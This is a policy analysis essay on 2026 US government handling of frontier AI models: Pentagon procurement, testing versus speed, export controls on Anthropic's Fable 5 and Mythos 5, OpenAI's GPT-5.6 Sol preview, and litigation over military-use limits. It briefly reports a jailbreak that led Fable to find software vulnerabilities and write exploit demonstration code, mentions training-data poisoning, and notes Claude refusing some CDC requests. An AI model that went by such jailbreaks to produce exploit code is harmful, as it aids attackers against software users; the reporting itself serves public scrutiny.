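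A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies with announced agreements were already on contract while others were still settling the details. The announcements gave no prices and no date for when the models would become available.

The Pentagon's main argument for having so many suppliers was that it should not depend on one. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, called it "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". He was criticizing Anthropic, whose Claude was already running on classified networks and which had fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on military use. Whoever was right in that dispute, a sole supplier can go out of business or fall behind, and its customer then has to start the slow authorization process again with another. Having several suppliers also fits the parity rule, since the company with the best model in January may not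 have it in June.

Only three of the eight companies, Google, OpenAI and SpaceX, are established developers of frontier models, one fewer than in July 2025, when Anthropic was among the four. SpaceX is on the list because it had absorbed xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are there mainly as providers of cloud infrastructure, and Nvidia is best known for making chips.

Reflection, a startup backed by Nvidia, is the odd case. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked why the Pentagon had chosen a company that had yet to release any AI model publicly. Michael had described open-source models as a new effort for the department, and with open models the buyer can hold the weights and inspect or modify them without the vendor's help. That may explain the choice, but the choice is still hard to reconcile with a policy of buying proven commercial products as they appear.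 Without a public release, the 30 days never start, and the Pentagon can't draw on outsiders' experience with the product.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On June 5, 2026, three days after signing the executive order on early access, President Trump extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security bureaucracy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced a Biden-era memorandum on the same subject. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The White House's *Fact Sheet* attributes dependence on single vendors, a worry Michael had also raised, to the older memorandum.

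Agencies must make the most advanced frontier models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They had 120 days, until October 3, to revise their purchasing procedures so they could quickly bring in new models from several vendors. The stated aim is to close "the capability gap between what is available to the public" and what national security staff have. Here too, the premise is that the government is behind the public.

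The memorandum doesn't specify when "without delay" begins, though. An agency could cite that phrase to request a model before its public release, or cite the purchasing provision to justify getting it when the public does. The memorandum also seeks "technological overmatch", meaning clear superiority over adversaries, which parity with the public can't provide if adversaries can obtain the same commercial models. It seems to call for both buying public products quickly and having something better than them, without giving priority to either.

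Agencies may depart from the preference for commercial technology and use customized models or develop their own where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. They should share the result with other agencies where possible. They also had 120 days to start joint exchanges of data and models across separate networks. An agency that had already adapted a model for a classified network could then save the next agency some of the work.

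Buying models quickly doesn't help if agencies lack the computers to run them. NSPM-11 gave officials 90 days to plan how all national security agencies would get enough computing power, including new high-security facilities. Building facilities takes much longer than revising a purchasing rule, so computing capacity could become the main cause of delay even if every "blocker" in Hegseth's memo were removed. A separate rule could also slow updates, because it bars vendors from materially modifying a deployed system without the government's knowledge and approval.

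### Whether speed comes at the expense of testing

Critics raised this concern as soon as the Pentagon announced the 2025 awards. For *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked the Pentagon how it had vetted the four companies' models. An official replied that the department would assess opportunities and risks during prototyping and was using "risk management practices" throughout, but the official would not elaborate.

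Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon took to make these awards. The department had also recently halved the office that oversees operational testing of new weapons and equipment. Khlaaf doubted that commercial models were the right starting point, arguing that they pose greater safety and security threats than models built for military purposes. Commercial developers train their models on enormous amounts of web text, and an adversary can plant material there that makes a model misbehave under particular conditions.

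The Pentagon's reply is reasonable for a genuine experiment, because a prototype is meant to show whether something works, and requiring proof beforehand would defeat that purpose. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental contracts may not need a full assessment, but pointed out that these contracts were meant for "critical national security challenges". Experiments can also do harm. If a company fine-tunes a model on military data, or trains it further on that data, outsiders may be able to extract some of the data from the model's answers. This risk was relevant to these contracts because Anthropic had announced that it would develop prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data.

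Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the CDAO's predecessor, took a position between the two. He was happy for staff to "play around" with the models, but he wanted evidence of reliability from both the companies' tests and the government's before anyone used them in operations. He also wanted to know whether the vendors had handed over their models' weights, which would let the government examine much more than a model's answers. Anthropic told DefenseScoop that it does not share its weights.

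In his memo of January 2026, Hegseth answers the critics more bluntly than the official had. He lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the Pentagon must eliminate blockers, and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He doesn't define alignment. In a memo on AI models, the word most naturally has the meaning AI researchers give it, the extent to which a model's goals and behavior match what people intend, though he could conceivably mean agreement between offices, as officials sometimes do. On the technical reading, he is claiming that a somewhat unreliable model today is better than a reliable one later.

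Whether that is true depends on the task. An agent that sorts maintenance requests and gets 2% of them wrong may still save a lot of time, because a mechanic will notice the mistakes. A 2% error rate in identifying targets could kill people before anyone notices. The memo estimates neither risk and applies the same judgment to everything from office work to what it calls "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The judgment is plausible for routine work, but applying it to targeting needs an argument, which the memo does not give.

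Hegseth proposes replacing slow advance testing with field trials. Operators would try new tools and give feedback "within days not years", and developers would quickly update the tools. This can beat formal tests at finding problems that users notice, such as a tool that crashes or ignores half a question. It is much worse at finding a convincing but false intelligence assessment, because the person reading it often has no independent way to check. It also works only if somebody collects the complaints and can act on them, which is difficult on isolated networks.

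The memo's measures of success could make this worse. Future funding will depend mainly on usage and "mission impact", and usage is far easier to count. The Department of War reported that GenAI.mil had 1.3 million users and "tens of millions of prompts" in its first five months. If that means 50 million, the average user sent about 38 prompts, or fewer than two a week. Warren complained that the Pentagon had cited only the amount of use as evidence of success and had given Congress no meaningful details about testing. She also asked in her letter how the department compares the accuracy of different vendors' models.

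There is also a safety argument for speed. Shanahan was sure that people in the Pentagon were already using commercial models without permission. If the official tool is months out of date, staff have a reason to keep doing so, which sends their questions to systems the department neither controls nor monitors. An approved model with only moderate testing may be safer. The argument is strongest for everyday office work, where staff are most tempted to use unapproved models, and is weak for systems that select targets.

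NSPM-11 is more cautious than Hegseth's memo. It requires testing and evaluation of AI systems across the national security agencies, and it provides for a test range if Congress funds it. Officials had 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard testing methods for review. The faster purchasing procedures were due the same day, five months after the Pentagon announced the agreements for its classified networks.

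Starting evaluations before a model's release would reduce the conflict between speed and testing. If a thorough evaluation takes two months and begins on release day, the Pentagon must either miss its 30-day target or skip part of the evaluation. The Commerce Department's testing center already examines some models before release, and military evaluators with testing access could do the same, finishing much of their work by launch day. They would still have to wait until the Pentagon had installed a model to test it with the military's own data, software and users. For operational uses, those tests need a deadline separate from the 30-day target.

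## The case for general release with few and public exceptions

In June 2026 the US government kept the best models of two developers from the public. Critics of those decisions think general release should be the rule, but most accept some exceptions. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), written on the day the company had to suspend access to its newest models, still supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if a statute sets out a fair and transparent process. On this view, any period in which officials approve a model's users should be short, the criteria for imposing it should be public, and the people it shuts out should have a right to appeal.

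Critics say the government treats similar companies differently, and that officials are using a power no law clearly grants or limits. They also object that users and researchers, including many people who defend networks, lose tools they need. Someone can agree with all of this and still think the newest models are dangerous, because the dispute is over who decides on access and by what rules.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

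Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable has strong safeguards, and anyone could use it. Mythos has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for cyber defenders.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a license before any foreign national could use either model, inside or outside the United States. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reported that the requirement covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for noncompliance, according to the Miami Herald, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic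 had roughly 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight that it tested on the exploit, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, produced the same demonstration. Anthropic had an incentive to play the report down, but the other models are publicly available, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the comparison. If the comparison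 holds, the government withdrew a model over something that people could already do with other models.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. When a member asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks itself and pointed to its AI testing center. Caution was also a reasonable argument for a halt, since on June 12 officials could not yet know whether the bypass would open up more dangerous abilities. A halt of a few days would have let them find out, but this one lasted much longer.

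In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter didn't address Fable, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). For several days, selected organizations could therefore use Mythos 5 while the public still couldn't use Fable, which has more safeguards.

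The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable came back on July 1, 19 days after Anthropic had shut it off. During the shutdown, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding work more often. Lutnick's June 30 letter cited Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce kept the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change, according to Cybersecurity News (2026).

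### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's first letter was an "is informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a single company, privately, that it now needs a license for something. The law firm Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is a regulation that allows license requirements where an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it finds no precedent for using that regulation to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

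Anthropic was also probably not exporting anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can legally count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology itself is released to them. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. A bill now before Congress would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power.

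The government's best answer is probably distillation, in which someone puts an enormous number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. The Harvard essay argues that this is probably not enough, because export rules don't restrict showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The comparison is good but imperfect, because Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories copy its models' abilities through distillation.

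Courts may never settle the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, and the department lifted the controls a week later.

The lack of limits worries critics as much as the doubtful legal basis. Mayer Brown notes that the same reasoning could cover many other cloud products with foreign users, especially security tools. Kessler told the committee that no other department had reviewed the letter and that none had to, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary license applications. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress had already asked, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), whether Commerce had followed the consultation and public notice process in the 2018 act. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who in the administration would decide.

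### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on June 25 that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small set of government-approved partners. The request came without a legal order, and it was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source gave the model's "Mythos-like" capability as the reason. Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

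OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 Sol and two smaller models on June 26 with roughly 20 partners. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean only that OpenAI told officials who they were. But in a briefing covered in WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI executives said the company sends the government a list of names and gets feedback on it. They couldn't explain how officials judge the names. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government was approving access customer by customer. It therefore seems right to call the partners "approved", although it is unclear whether officials turned anyone down.

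OpenAI went along with the request but wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default". It objected that the arrangement kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company presented its cooperation as the quickest way to a broad release.

The Commerce Department's testing center then examined the models, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI made the models generally available on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced a worldwide rollout over the following 24 hours.

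The public may have lost less than the full 13 days to the delay. According to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026), OpenAI had planned two more weeks of human attempts to break the safeguards before launch. OpenAI later said that work with preview partners had strengthened the safeguards. Most people could keep using GPT-5.5, but security teams outside the preview lost more. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, Sol scored 73.5% against 47.9% for GPT-5.5. Attackers also had to wait for this improvement, which was the purpose of the restriction.

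### Informal licensing

Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, argues that since Mythos the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime for AI, without consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, calls it a "backdoor licensing regime" that officials have built by repurposing existing legal authorities. Roytburg and Nolan quote both, and also report critics' warning that the government can decide which companies reach the market if there are no published criteria or appeal process.

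Iwry's description fits Anthropic's case almost literally, since Commerce used an export law to require a license. It fits OpenAI's less well, because officials used no legal authority in that case. Ball's "informal" better describes a request that a company feels unable to refuse. Such a request is also harder for outsiders to challenge than an order. Legion could take an export control letter to court, but a customer missing from OpenAI's list would have had little to challenge.

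The two companies also fared very differently, though Quartz reported that OpenAI and the administration both regarded GPT-5.6 as about equal to Mythos 5. Anthropic had about 90 minutes before it had to shut people out, while OpenAI negotiated a preview and kept some customers. Timing explains part of the difference, since Fable was already public when the concern arose and Sol was not.

Early cooperation doesn't explain why Anthropic got a letter and OpenAI got a request, because both companies cooperated. Axios' source said that OpenAI had been working with officials on its release since before the order against Anthropic, and the US government was among those who spent weeks attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch.

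Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court at the time. Lutnick's letter may have been unrelated to that dispute, but without published criteria the Commerce Department can't easily prove it. The four members of Congress asked whether other public models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against one standard, and whether any other developer would get an equivalent letter.

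Opponents of the June restrictions don't agree on a remedy. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which would in effect replace informal licensing with open licensing. People who distrust licensing altogether could object that a statute might turn a two-week delay into a permanent requirement, and that a startup would find the paperwork harder than OpenAI would. More rules for frontier model releases are probably coming, since Kessler told the committee he expects the government to develop them.

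### Users in allied countries

The June 12 order made no exception for friendly governments or their citizens. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but British users lost the model along with everyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by Louise Marie Hurel of the British defense think tank RUSI, concludes that allied users can lose a frontier model overnight if the US government wishes.

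Anthropic's foreign customers also waited longer to get Mythos 5 back. The June 26 exemption went to American organizations. The export controls were gone by June 30, but Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its other Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, could have the model. A Quartz (2026) report on OpenAI's July 9 launch still described Mythos 5 as restricted to a narrow set of American organizations. By contrast, OpenAI planned to add some international partners in the second week of its preview, and its general release began worldwide.

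Hurel accepts that governments may need access to new models and that some users should get more access than others, but objects to a classified threshold and to criteria that outsiders can't see. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act sets out in published articles when its AI Office may demand information from developers, evaluate their models and bring in independent experts. The comparison is fair but limited, because those articles concern the evaluation of models, while the American dispute is mostly about who may use them.

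Hurel expects restrictions like these to push allies toward building their own models, and cites a planned British "sovereign" model and new European Commission proposals. Those projects were probably under way before June, so they are better evidence of an existing worry than of a reaction to the cutoff. RUSI's commentary also raises the question of whether the 30 days of early access in the June executive order are the minimum a security review needs or just what could be negotiated. The dispute over the earlier 90-day draft suggests that the length was negotiated.

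### The government's reply, case by case

The administration responds that cooperation is voluntary, that the restrictions were temporary, and that the government has no veto. The executive order supports the last claim. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) noted that it gives officials no authority to approve or block launches. When Mitchell reported in July that OpenAI had received a "green light", a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

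Anthropic acted under threat of criminal penalties, so that description does not fit its case. Commerce did not breach the order's clause against mandatory licensing, because that clause doesn't cover export law. But from June 12 to June 30 the government, not the company, in practice decided how widely Fable was released. The government had a veto and used it after the launch rather than before. The restriction was temporary, as officials say, but Anthropic's promises about future models outlast it and Commerce can impose it again.

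OpenAI's case is closer to the official account. The company described its cooperation as voluntary, and the preview lasted about as long as the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. He told CNBC that the process was a "collaborative back and forth" in which federal reviewers raised concerns for the company to resolve. But according to Quartz, he also named Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as part of an approval process, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that no permission was needed.

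OpenAI never refused, so the consequences of refusing are unknown. But it had watched Commerce take a competitor's models offline two weeks earlier. In July, Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, was asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. A company that hears this from him will probably not treat the program as optional.

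### What public rules would have to settle

In early July officials could still say they would soon stop improvising, because they were negotiating voluntary standards. The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and clarify who may have access. But the finished framework stayed secret. In September, a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked for its publication, arguing that secrecy favors the large companies that have seen it, as Stan reported.

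A nonprofit, the Protect Democracy Project, sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that same month. The White House cyber office later declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, so developers outside the briefings still lack the published criteria that the critics wanted in June.

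The reasons for keeping the hacking tests secret don't apply to the rules on what triggers a restriction, how long it can last, who qualifies as a trusted partner and how to contest a decision.

A right of appeal is harder to design. Both restrictions in June ended sooner than most court cases would. If a model stays public during the appeal, an emergency order achieves nothing, and attackers keep any vulnerabilities they find in the meantime. If the model goes offline, the company may win its appeal too late for it to matter. One compromise would let the government halt access at once but require it to show the company its evidence within two or three days. The halt would expire after two weeks unless an independent panel extended it. Under that rule, Commerce would have had to answer Anthropic's comparison with eight other models by June 26 or let Fable return.

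Rules for the government would also not cover restrictions that developers set themselves. In September Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available and kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Hurel wants shared, published standards for these commercial tiers too. If a company turns a researcher away, the researcher can at least try a competitor, but that helps only if one sells an equally capable model.

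## The case for limits on military use that the government cannot waive

People who want binding limits on military use think that what the government may do with a model matters more than when it gets one. If the Pentagon used an AI model to build files on millions of Americans, for example, few of those Americans would care whether it had received the model a month before or after the public did.

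Supporters of such limits disagree about who should set them. A developer can prohibit certain uses in its contract and refuse to sell without those terms, or Congress can prohibit the uses by statute and have independent assessors check that agencies comply. A contractual limit takes effect as soon as both sides sign, but it covers only one company's product, and the military can buy from another. A statute would cover every supplier and any model the government built for itself, but Congress would have to pass it. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the main test so far of what happens when the customer objects to a contractual limit.

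### Anthropic's two exclusions

Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for Pentagon work was looser than its public one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon did not treat these prohibitions as a danger at the time, and its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

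In fall 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth made this a general rule in his January 2026 memo, which gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), this means AI has to meet only the legal standard the military applies to force in general, not a special requirement of "meaningful human control". Hegseth did not explicitly rescind the Pentagon's older preference for such control, so commanders could disagree about whether it still applies.

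Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two exclusions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, explained why in emails to the Pentagon's Emil Michael. He argued that Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, given how grave a mistake could be. That objection might not apply to a more reliable model.

His objection to surveillance was partly about reliability too, since Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An agency might lawfully hold location records, purchases and social media posts for a million people but lack the analysts to read them. A model can read them all and write a profile of each person. A more capable model makes this problem worse, and a promise to obey the law doesn't help, because Anthropic's complaint is that the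 law allows too much.

### The breakdown in February 2026

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had other vendors who had never raised them. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

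Amodei publicly refused on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor if it wanted one.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that already relied on it, like the Pentagon, six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred a firm that sewed Army uniforms from using Claude for its payroll. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute gave Hegseth the power to impose that ban on contractors.

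The formal designation followed on March 3, supported by a four-page memo in which Michael described Anthropic as a hostile party and an unacceptable threat. On March 4 he emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued twice on March 9, once in a federal trial court in California and once in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

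The California case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement statute covering the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the designation did not meet this definition, because Congress had written the law for covert attacks and Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. Lin also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by giving it no notice or chance to respond beforehand.

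Much of the evidence for retaliation came from the government's own documents. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The official rationale also changed during the case. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. By the summer, government lawyers had dropped that argument and argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update. Lin set the designation aside but left the Pentagon free to stop buying from Anthropic. She also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

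The D.C. Circuit case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition. On April 8, three judges refused to suspend the designation under that act while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a limited financial loss to one company against having judges manage military purchasing during a war.

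On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the reasoning of Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote for the majority. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and Katsas held that the person's motive is irrelevant. Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. Katsas answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions forever.

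Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, the company that replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Her worry seems justified, because every developer shapes its model's behavior through training, and Anthropic differed mainly in having insisted on limits and questioned a military use.

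The rulings interpret two different statutes and are compatible in that respect. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. The rulings are much harder to reconcile on the Constitution. Lin found that the government would not have acted as it did without Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. In April, its judges had also called the refusal the impetus for the designation, in an order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Lin was also judging the social media orders from Trump and Hegseth, which went well beyond the Pentagon's own systems and contain most of the insults. That explains some of the difference, but both courts also examined a memo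 by Michael and drew opposite conclusions about why the Pentagon acted.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20. Morse predicted that day that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until the court acts, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

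Neither court had to decide whether the military should accept the two exclusions. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would only protect a company from punishment for insisting on such terms, and the Pentagon could still buy from another supplier.

### The limits in OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon for classified networks on February 27, the day of Anthropic's deadline, and Sam Altman later called the deal "definitely rushed", as The Intercept reported. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines. The Pentagon may not use the company's technology for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI also opposed the designation of Anthropic and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms.

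Two of OpenAI's red lines match Anthropic's exclusions, yet the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI and punished Anthropic. The contract language explains part of the difference. OpenAI's published clause first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, and then adds limits that refer mostly to existing law and policy.

OpenAI relies on more than the contract. It supplies the model only through the cloud and keeps control of its "safety stack", which includes classifiers it can run and update. OpenAI staff with security clearances also work alongside the government. The contract documents obtained by The Intercept provide for OpenAI engineers at combatant commands and other "warfighting support settings". OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which a cloud-only deployment excludes.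 Cloud-only deployment is an obstacle for a drone that has lost its radio link, but less of an obstacle for one with a good connection, because a model in a distant data center could still choose the target.

### A ban compared with a promise to obey the law

A contractual ban on a military use applies even if the military's lawyers conclude that the use is legal. A promise to obey existing law adds little to the military's obligations, though it may give the vendor grounds to end the contract.

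Suppose an official wants a model to identify everyone who attended a series of protests, using phone location data bought from a broker. Under an "any lawful use" contract, the official can go ahead if a government lawyer says this is legal. Under Anthropic's exclusion, the official also has to ask whether it is mass surveillance of Americans. The government would usually answer that question too, because Anthropic can't see how the military uses Claude. But an honest official would have a clearer reason to stop, and an inspector reviewing the case later would have a stricter standard to apply.

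OpenAI's published clause on weapons is closer to a promise to obey the law. It rules out using its AI to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The clause prohibits nothing where none of these requires human control, and the Pentagon writes its own policy. In June, President Trump's memorandum NSPM-11 gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons. The update could be a major policy change, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

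OpenAI says it anticipated this problem by tying the contract to the laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text supports this for one requirement, on testing, because it cites the directive and its date, January 25, 2023, but the sentence about human control has no date. Secret parts of the contract may supply one, but under the published wording the Pentagon could argue that a new policy changes what the contract allows.

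The limits on surveillance are stronger because the two sides added language on March 2. The original clause barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing authorities. The addition bars deliberate tracking or monitoring of Americans, including through personal data that the government buys. Agencies have often bought such data without a warrant, so this language appears to prohibit some things that the law allows. It also isn't limited to "mass" surveillance, so it is broader than Anthropic's exclusion in that respect.

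The new clause still leaves room for argument. It opens with "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer might read as permitting any lawful surveillance, and the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" exclude accidental collection. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement, but this protects Americans only until the parties sign one, which may have different terms.

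Even a clear ban can be waived if both parties agree to change it. Michael told the California court that Anthropic's leaders had said, at a meeting in December 2025, that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a red line. Anthropic could therefore have waived the limit at the government's request, though the government could not have waived it alone.

### Why the government objects to a vendor's veto

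Hegseth wrote on February 27 that "unelected tech executives" should not determine the fate of the armed forces. His language was angry, but the argument is serious. Voters can remove a president, Congress can change the law or cut off money, and courts can review some of what the military does. Voters did not elect Amodei, and Anthropic can change its usage policy without asking them. If the law permits a military action and elected leaders have decided on it, it is hard to see why a software supplier's opinion should prevail.

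The practical argument against such limits is that they could make a tool unreliable in a crisis. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. But he objects to a vendor supplying an essential tool while controlling which lawful uses are acceptable, because commanders then can't be certain what they may do with it. Words such as "mass" and "autonomous" are imprecise, and a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers to interpret them. If the military has several suppliers, the same order might be acceptable on one system and prohibited on another.

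The Pentagon could point to two incidents, but neither is strong evidence of a veto. In the first, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation, which news reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Michael wrote that this raised concern that the company might disable its software, but Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the operation. In the second, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found in 2025 that Claude refused some of its requests. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model, which Anthropic then helped to adapt.

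The democratic argument is strongest where Congress has considered a use and allowed it. It is weaker where the law is silent or out of date, as Anthropic says it is on surveillance with AI. In those cases, "any lawful use" leaves the decision mostly to the executive branch's own lawyers, with little say for voters or Congress. The word "veto" also exaggerates a seller's power when the buyer has alternatives, as Hegseth said he did. The word is more accurate if the military depends on one supplier, but the military could fix that by hiring several, without banning suppliers from setting limits.

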